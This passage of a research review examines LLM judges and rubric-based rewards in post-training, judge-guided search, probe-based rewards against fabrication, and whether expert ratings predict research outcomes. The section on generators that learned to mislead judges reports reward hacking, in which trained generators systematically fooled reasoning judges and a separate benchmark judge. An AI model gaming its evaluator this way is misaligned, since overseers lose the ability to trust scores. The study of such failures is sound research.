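Developers can also combine verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones. A survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites work in which this combination did better than either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics, where a correct final answer would otherwise earn full reward.

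### Do more accurate judges train better generators?

Zhang and colleagues used Gunjal and colleagues' medical and scientific questions to test three choices in the design of a judge. The judge either answered true or false for each criterion or gave it a score from 0 to 10. It wrote its critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. It assessed either one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once.

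They trained two small generators (Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B) with each of two judges (Qwen2.5-3B and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B) and tested the trained generators on four sets of questions, which gives 16 comparisons for each choice. They measured the judges' accuracy separately, in eight settings.

| Change to the judge | Judge's accuracy | Trained generator's test score |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Higher in 3 of 8 settings | Higher in 10 of 16 |
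| Critique after the verdict | Best of the three options in 5 of 8 | Best or tied for best in 12 of 16 |
| Whole rubric in one call | Lower in 7 of 8 | Higher in 6 of 16 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more accurate judging doesn't always train a better generator. The evidence comes mainly from the first row. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, switching to 0-to-10 scores lowered accuracy in all four settings, but the generators trained on those scores did better in seven of eight comparisons. In the other two rows, the more accurate option usually trained the better generator.

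The study's accuracy figures for true-or-false verdicts and 0-to-10 scores are not on quite the same scale, because a verdict was either right or wrong, while a score got partial credit for being close to the average score of three other models. The gains in training were also modest, and 10 or more wins out of 16 would happen by chance nearly a quarter of the time even if the comparisons were independent.

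The finding is still plausible because training depends on how the judge ranks a group of outputs, and a judge that is too strict about everything can still rank them correctly even though it loses accuracy. Finer scores also reduced ties in all eight settings.

Ties may matter less than the arithmetic suggests, though. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B gave true-or-false verdicts on Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers, which were scored in groups of eight. Over the first 80 training steps, all eight scores were identical in 39% of groups when the judge wrote no critique, and in only 6% when it wrote one before its verdict. The two trained generators scored almost the same, at 0.262 and 0.261 on HealthBench and 0.323 and 0.321 on the other medical test. Ties may have slowed training somewhat without changing the final scores.

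Putting the critique after the verdict helped most with the weaker judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that writes its critique first can get it wrong and then base its verdict on it. Assessing the whole rubric in one call also hurt the weaker judge more. That judge marked criteria "true" more often, particularly those early and in the middle of the list.

With a larger generator, Qwen2.5-7B, the 0-to-10 scores did better in three of four comparisons, and using one call per criterion did better in two of four. A developer with a strong judge can probably save money by scoring all the criteria in one call.

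GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the reference labels, and GPT-OSS-120B also graded the trained generators. No human experts took part. "Accurate" here therefore means that a judge agreed with stronger models, and "better" means that GPT-OSS-120B gave a generator's outputs higher scores.

### Judge guidance without training

Zhang and colleagues also tried using judges to improve answers without changing the generator. In best-of-N, the judge picks one of N candidate answers, and its pick scored higher than a single attempt in all 32 settings. The average gain rose from 7.8 points out of 100 with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40.

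This result is close to what the normal model of selection predicts. The best of 40 draws from a bell curve lies 2.1 times as far above average as the best of 4, and the observed gain grew 2.2 times. The experiment showed no sign of over-optimisation, though 40 candidates make a fairly small search. The judge had the same rubric as the final grader, so the experiment shows that a judge can apply a given rubric well enough to select answers, which is easier than selecting good answers without a rubric.

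For revision, the judge chose up to three kinds of improvement from a list of eight and wrote advice. The generator then rewrote its answer once. Scores rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Qwen3-30B-A3B's advice raised scores more than GPT-OSS-20B's in every matched comparison.

Beam search, in which the judge scores unfinished answers and the generator continues only the most promising, was less reliable. With 20 continuations per step and the best five kept, it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on medical questions from 26.4 to as much as 52.3. But Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.1 on science questions with a single ordinary answer and between 40.5 and 54.8 with beam search. Unfinished answers may be harder to judge than finished ones. In their comparison, Romano and colleagues also found that using scores for unfinished answers to steer a search made results worse.

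### Generators that learned to mislead judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied what happens when a generator trains long enough to get very good at raising its judge's score. Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced human raters with a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, and treated its scores as the standard. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it, using about 164,000 outputs that it had scored from 0 to 9.

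Some of the judges gave a score immediately. The others reasoned first, having been trained on the standard's written reasoning. The researchers used these judges to train three generators of four to eight billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps on general requests, including creative writing.

Generators trained with judges that didn't reason showed ordinary over-optimisation. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their judge, while the standard's scores rose for a time and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall. A penalty for drifting away from the original model didn't prevent it either.

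With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the standard's scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that a generator had learned a systematic way to mislead judges instead of answering well. It used the same strategy in all 100 outputs they inspected. A developer looking only at the scores would have mistaken this for success. The standard's instructions already warned against attempts to mislead it, and rewriting the instructions several times didn't help.

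The strategy also misled a different judge, GPT-4.1, though this judge was also made by OpenAI. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama-3.1-8B generator trained with the smaller reasoning judge used the strategy to win 89.6% of the time, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. The other two generators did much worse, so a generator will not always find a strategy that transfers to another judge.

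The agreement figures did not predict the problems in training. The table shows each judge's agreement with the standard on 738 held-out outputs (Krippendorff's α) and the result of training generators on its scores.

| Judge | Agreement with the standard | Generators' scores from the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the standard | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
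| 8B, reasoning, without the standard's reasoning to learn from | 0.860 | Stayed well below the judge's own scores |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the standard's reasoning | 0.859 | Very high |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the standard's reasoning | 0.893 | Very high |

Generators trained with the highest-agreement judge failed by the standard, while those trained with the lowest-agreement judge did very well. Two of the reasoning judges had practically identical agreement, but their generators had opposite results. This is less surprising because the 738 outputs used to measure agreement came from the same collection as the judges' training data, and ordinary models had written them before any of these generators existed. A test on such outputs can't show how a judge will score text from a generator that has been trained against that judge for a thousand steps.

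The standard's reasoning seems to have caused the difference. A plausible explanation is that a judge trained on that reasoning learns the standard's weaknesses along with its strengths, so a generator that learns to exploit a weakness in the judge can usually exploit it in the standard too. If so, the standard's high scores are not good evidence that reasoning judges train better generators. The slow gains before step 700 may have been real improvements, but we can't tell without human ratings.

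The standard gave even higher scores to generators trained with judges that reasoned at greater length, writing about 980 tokens per verdict rather than about 200 or 40. Reasoning judges take a lot of computing power. Liu and colleagues needed 32 graphics processors to run them and another 32 to train the generators, and 1,200 training steps took about 120 hours.

Pairwise judging took even more computation, because eight outputs make 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long as with single scores. A Llama generator trained with a pairwise reasoning judge still got high scores by misleading the judge, winning 90.8% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard and scoring 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

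Reading a few dozen outputs would have exposed this strategy. Someone skimming the outputs could miss a subtler one, such as writing stories that exploit the judge's preferences but still read reasonably well.

### Rewards read from a model's internal features

A reward can come from a model's internal activity instead of a judge's written verdict. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) took the reward from features, which are patterns in that activity that correspond to concepts such as whether a claim is true. They read the features with probes, small classifiers trained on the same activity.

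The training aims to make Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, fabricate less in long factual answers. One pair of probes finds claims that are probably false. The generator must then correct or withdraw each flagged claim, and another pair of probes scores the attempt. During training, these probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model, so they are harder for the generator to fool.

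The complete system produced 58% fewer fabrications than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained generator making fewer false claims before any correction. Another 13 came from repairing errors, and 35 came indirectly, because the rest of an answer became more accurate once it contained a correction. With the same monitoring and corrections, the original model produced about 31% fewer fabrications than it did alone. The trained generator made nearly as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't simply become vague.

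One drawback of the training was that the generator almost never kept a true claim when the probes wrongly flagged it, whereas the original model did so 29% to 44% of the time. This is expected, because the reward gave nothing for keeping a claim. False alarms were fairly rare, at about one per answer, and the 58% already accounts for the harm they caused.

In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues trained the generator on a prompted judge's scores, and the generator fabricated more than before. They think this happened because the judge was poor at telling good corrections from bad ones. This is weak evidence against prompted judges in general, because the judge was Gemma itself, the paper gives no figures, and the researchers found the experiment too expensive to repeat with their final method.

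A comparison without training is more informative. Gemma wrote up to 256 corrections or retractions for each flagged claim, and either the probes or Gemma as a prompted judge picked one. A single attempt properly resolved about 17% of the fabrications that the probes had caught. Choosing from 256 raised this to 34% with the probes and 22% with the judge. Gemma's internal activity evidently contained more information about which corrections were good than its written scores did.

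But the probes had also been trained on more than 600,000 corrections and retractions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had graded with the help of web search. The prompted judge had no such training, so the comparison is partly between a trained judge and an untrained one. Once the probes were trained, using them to compute the rewards for 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 or more for having Gemini look everything up.

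The method depends on those labels. A web search can usually show whether a claim is true, but labels for stories or hypotheses would have to come from readers or experts. Gemma may well represent something like "this ending is earned", but a developer would need many expert ratings to find that representation and check that it matches what experts mean.

### A human check on trained storytellers

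Liu, Muston and colleagues, who studied rewritten five-sentence stories, also had a person compare the results of training. They trained three generators on a judge's scores and kept Gemini 3 Flash, the judge that agreed best with people, out of training to use it for evaluation. They penalised rewrites more than three times as long as the original and stopped training once the reward levelled off.

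One training version used a small judge, Selene, that scored only narrativity, the number of plot stages a reader can find. Another used Prometheus, which scored overall quality. The narrativity reward worked better for all three generators. Gemini scored each story from 1 to 3 on logic, rational connection and completeness, and the study used the lowest of the three scores. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 2.08 before training, 2.40 with the overall reward and 2.55 with the narrativity reward. Endings written by people averaged 2.81. The two rewards came from different judges, so the narrower criterion may not be the only reason for the difference.

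A co-author who hadn't taken part in the earlier ratings then compared endings for 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them. In 72% of the comparisons, this reader preferred the Llama generator trained on narrativity to one trained to imitate human-written endings. The result is unlikely to be chance, but it reflects one person's preference, and the true figure could be from about 58% to 83%.

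The imitation-trained generator was also a weak baseline. It wrote the ending in which Kimmy goes shopping in Paris after dying in a plane crash, and Gemini scored it below the untrained model on logic. The reader didn't compare the reward-trained generator with the untrained one, so the test doesn't measure how much people would notice the improvement from training.

On those 50 prompts, Gemini gave the imitation-trained generator the higher narrativity score, 4.82 to 4.58 out of 5. That generator copied so much of the original endings that it kept their plot stages, even when they no longer made sense. The reader evidently cared more about whether the story made sense than about narrativity, which the reward measured. Training on narrativity seems to have made the stories more coherent as a side effect, which a developer could not have counted on.

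## Do later outcomes bear out judges and experts?

Agreement studies treat experts' ratings as the right answer, but an expert's rating of an untested idea is partly a forecast, and it can be wrong. If experts forecast badly, a judge that reproduces their ratings perfectly will forecast just as badly, yet it will score higher in an agreement study than a judge that forecasts better.

Researchers can check ratings of scientific ideas against three later outcomes: whether the idea works when somebody tries it, whether other researchers take it up, and whether the resulting paper collects citations. An idea can succeed on one and fail on another, since other researchers may ignore a useful method or take up a false hypothesis.

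### The same ideas before and after the experiments

Two linked studies followed research ideas from proposal to finished project. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers in natural language processing wrote one idea each, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated ideas on the same seven topics. Then 79 researchers rated 49 ideas from each source without knowing where they came from. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. Overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones. The human ideas may not have been the writers' best, since 37 of the 49 thought of theirs during the study.

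The reviewers agreed with one another only weakly. When half of them picked out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of five model judges matched the reviewers 53.3% of the time. All five judges' accuracies are multiples of 1/60, so the test probably used about 60 ideas, which is too few to distinguish 53.3% from either 56.1% or 50%.

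An LLM judge had also chosen which generated ideas the reviewers saw. Ideas that a person chose from the same pool had an average overall score of 5.34, compared with 4.85 for the judge's choices, though with 49 ideas in each set the difference could be due to chance. The pool held 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 of them were clearly different from one another.

The second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing whether a person or an AI had proposed each idea.

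| Quality | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four qualities. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that their early lead disappeared. A judge that agreed perfectly with the first reviewers would have preferred the AI ideas, and the experiments did not support that preference.

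The reviewers' comments suggest why. Those who read only a proposal often assumed the method would work, so they partly rated how good the idea would be if it succeeded. Some proposals also called for more work than was practical. Six AI ideas included studies with human raters, but the researchers used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. In one project, on prompts for different cultures, an LLM judge replaced native speakers, and a reviewer doubted the results for that reason. Leaving out these six ideas didn't change the overall finding.

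The researchers spent less time on the AI ideas (94 hours against 113), which may have hurt the results slightly. But the reviewers found the two groups of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas, with code of equal quality.

The later scores are still expert opinions, even though the reviewers had seen the results. The AI ideas' novelty scores fell by about a point, although an idea doesn't become less original because it fails. Disappointing results may have lowered the reviewers' opinion of the ideas' other qualities too.

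The correlation between the two sets of scores is the useful figure for choosing among ideas. For effectiveness, it was 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. Across all four qualities, it ranged from −0.32 to 0.21. There were so few ideas that the true correlation for effectiveness could be as high as about 0.5, and the small number of reviews per idea would lower any measured correlation. So Si and colleagues haven't shown that expert ratings of proposals are useless, but their data give little reason to rely on them.

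### Predicting which of two ideas performs better

Benchmark results provide a way to check predictions without asking reviewers again. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that the same paper had compared on at least three benchmarks. The task was to predict from descriptions which method had won on more benchmarks. The test set had 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after the main model's training data ended.

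Twenty-five researchers made predictions on 45 of these pairs, five to a pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority verdict was right on 48.9% of the pairs, no better than chance. Choosing the best person for each topic after seeing the results raised this only to 60%. An individual's prediction matched the group's majority 75% of the time, only slightly above the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins. A judge that always agreed with the experts' majority would therefore have predicted the results of these pairs no better than chance.

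One system combined a search for related papers with a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs. It was right on 64.4% of the 45 pairs and 77% of the full test set. Training the model to write out its reasoning first lowered accuracy to 48%. Fein and colleagues saw a similar but smaller drop in judges of Reddit stories.

Wen and colleagues understate the accuracy of prompted models when they report that the models did no better than guessing, with GPT-4.1 at 51.9%. A model got credit only if it picked the right winner in both presentation orders, so one that guessed separately each time would score 25%. For example, if a model picks the same winner in both orders on 80% of pairs and is right both times on 52% of all pairs, it is right on 65% of the pairs where it is consistent. With half credit for the other pairs, its accuracy would be 62%, which is a fairer figure to compare with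 the experts' 48.9%.

The trained system also predicted whether 33 new methods from Si and colleagues' projects had beaten their baselines. These results were unpublished, so the system could not have read them. It was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%), but with so few cases, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 80%. If most of the new methods failed, always predicting that the baseline would win might have been as accurate.

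Training seems to help most on data similar to the training data. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a model with eight billion parameters on results from public leaderboards in language processing. It got 77.1% of new pairs of ideas right in both orders, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it got 45.7% right, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0%.

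### What current models can forecast

The newest test is more demanding because the models had to predict a number. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) showed five current models a working solution to a machine-learning competition, the solution's score and a proposed change to its code. The models predicted the score after the change, and the researchers compared their predictions with the actual results of 269 changes across eight competitions.

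In the table, the correlation is the square root of the reported R². The last column, calculated from the reported R² and slopes, shows how much the real result changed, on average, for each unit of predicted change.

| Model | Correlation with real change | Right direction | Real change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.70 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.64 | 78% | 0.72 |
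| GPT-6 Astra | 0.62 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.42 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.36 | 69% | 0.62 |

These forecasts are useful because, in the normal model of selection, choosing ideas by Opus 5.5's predictions would achieve 70% of the possible gain. Bansal and colleagues also found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas.

They conclude that every model underestimates large changes, because when the real change was 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted only 1.2. But a forecaster who is unsure should make predictions less extreme than the results. Someone deciding which experiment to run knows the prediction and wants to know the result. The last column shows that the results were smaller than predicted, so by this measure the models exaggerated.

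The correlations may be lower in a real search, where all the ideas are supposed to help. The researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, which widened the range of results. Accuracy also varied between competitions. Opus 5.5's correlation was 0.97 for classifying toxic comments and 0.62 for recognising dog breeds. One change meant to make the dog-breed program worse was a tenfold increase in a penalty on large weights. Opus 5.5 expected the score to drop by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00.

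Records of earlier experiments also improve predictions. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 experiments in training and running AI models. When a model had access to the results of earlier experiments in the same environment, the rank correlation between its predictions and the results of untried changes rose by 0.27. This often helped more than switching models or allowing more reasoning. A laboratory may therefore gain more from recording its failed experiments than from rewriting its judge's prompt.

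All of this evidence comes from AI research, where an experiment can take minutes and produces a number. In biology, results take longer and, as with Co-Scientist's laboratory tests, are harder to compare.

### When the expert's answer is wrong

Experts can also be wrong about answers they have worked out carefully. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unpublished research calculations supplied by physicists. Most would take a leading specialist up to a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but when the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answer was right in every case.

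*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in established benchmarks. In three collections of exercises and exam questions, physicists examined 152 cases where a benchmark had marked all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts wrong. The model was wrong in four. In the rest, the question or official solution contained an error, or the grading program had rejected a correct answer, such as P/(3√6) written as √6P/18. In a set of 50 problems written by condensed matter specialists, the physicists corrected 29 and dropped one, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

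The 152 cases don't show how common errors are in the answer keys. The physicists looked only at questions the model had apparently failed, so they would have missed any mistake that the model and the key shared.

When some expert labels are wrong, a worse judge can score higher in an agreement study than a better one. Suppose experts are right about 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions. A perfect judge agrees with them 80% of the time, while a judge that gives the same answers as the experts, including the wrong ones, agrees 100% of the time. A physics expert can recheck the calculation and admit a mistake, but an expert who calls a hypothesis unoriginal or a story's ending unearned has no calculation to recheck, so the disagreement counts against the judge. As judges improve, a larger share of these disagreements may be the experts' mistakes, but nobody can assume that the expert is wrong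 in any particular case.

Being good at solving problems also doesn't mean being good at choosing them. Chandra and colleagues say that when they asked AI agents for new problems, the agents dwelt on details a physicist might find uninteresting. This was their experience, and they did not measure it.

### Picking the hypothesis that researchers pursued

It is easier to see whether researchers take up an idea than whether the idea is true. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, used 1,323 published papers from 12 fields. For each paper, a model received the background, the research question and 16 hypotheses, including the paper's own.

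They compared two ways of finding it. GPT-5 read all 16 hypotheses and listed the five most plausible. Seven smaller open models made no explicit judgment at all. Each read one hypothesis at a time after the background and question, and the score was its average surprise,

−(1/n) × Σ log p(token)

where n is the number of tokens in the hypothesis and p is the probability the model gave each token. The hypothesis with the lowest score was the model's choice.

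The open models found the authors' hypothesis in 33% of papers on average, compared with 16.6% for GPT-5 and 6.25% for guessing. Using the models' raw outputs before they were converted into probabilities worked about as well on average. This variant also produced the highest single result, 53.1%, with a model of only one billion parameters, though that was the best of 14 combinations.

It would be surprising if such a small model understood the science best. Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge that the authors' hypotheses may simply be more fluent than the 15 alternatives, which would make their text easier to predict. They also tried only one prompted model and one prompt. Even if the method works here, it could be risky for choosing new ideas, because it gives the best score to the hypothesis that the model can predict most easily.

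The answer key also didn't match the task, because GPT-5 had to choose the most plausible and well-supported hypotheses, while the key recorded which one the authors had pursued. In Earth science, GPT-5's five choices included the authors' hypothesis for only 18.5% of papers, well below the 31% expected from guessing, so it evidently favored other hypotheses consistently. Some of those could be true, since nobody had tested all 15 alternatives.

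Researchers choose hypotheses partly for reasons unrelated to truth, such as their equipment and funding. Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work. Hypotheses that fail may also never appear in a paper. A judge that learns from published papers may therefore learn what researchers like to study and which results tend to get published.

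Citations have similar problems and take years to accumulate. Papers in large fields and papers by well-known authors collect more of them, and some citations are criticisms. If laboratories start using judges to choose projects, uptake and citations will stop being independent evidence, because the ideas that judges rank highly will get the money and attention. A funder could prevent this by supporting a few randomly chosen low-ranked ideas and comparing their results with those of the high-ranked ones.

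### What could count as an outcome for a story

No experiment can show that an expert was wrong about a story. In the story studies, the upvotes in LitBench come closest to a later outcome, but they measure popularity on one forum. Sales, prizes and rereading could also serve as later outcomes.

Book sales mostly reflect decisions people make before reading the book. Publicity, price, the cover and the author's name all affect those decisions, and many people may buy a book that few finish. Most drafts never go on sale, so sales figures also can't show how well a judge chooses among drafts, as it must in a best-of-N search.

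A prize at least means that knowledgeable people read the book. But a jury's decision is itself an expert judgment, which other experts may dispute, and the jury can choose only among the books entered. Both prizes and sales are also flawed tests of an LLM judge, because the model may recognise a famous book from its training data and score it highly for that reason.

Whether people finish or reread a story is more direct evidence of how they experienced it, but people finish short stories more easily than long ones, and a cliffhanger can keep them reading a story they don't much like. They may reread a story because they love it, because it confused them, or because a teacher assigned it. People also usually choose the stories they start, so a story's readers are not typical of readers in general.

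A randomised experiment could remove many of these problems. A reading app could take 20 new drafts of similar length for each prompt, hide who or what wrote them, and give each reader either the judge's favourite or a draft picked at random. It could then record who finishes the story and who returns to it a month later. If the judge's favourites did no better than the random drafts on either measure, the judge would be of little use to the app, even if it agreed closely with editors.

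The owner would still have to decide which reader response counts as success, such as remembering a story or rereading it. Readers may remember a disturbing story for years without ever wanting to read it again, and a parent may reread a gentle bedtime story every night because it puts a child to sleep.
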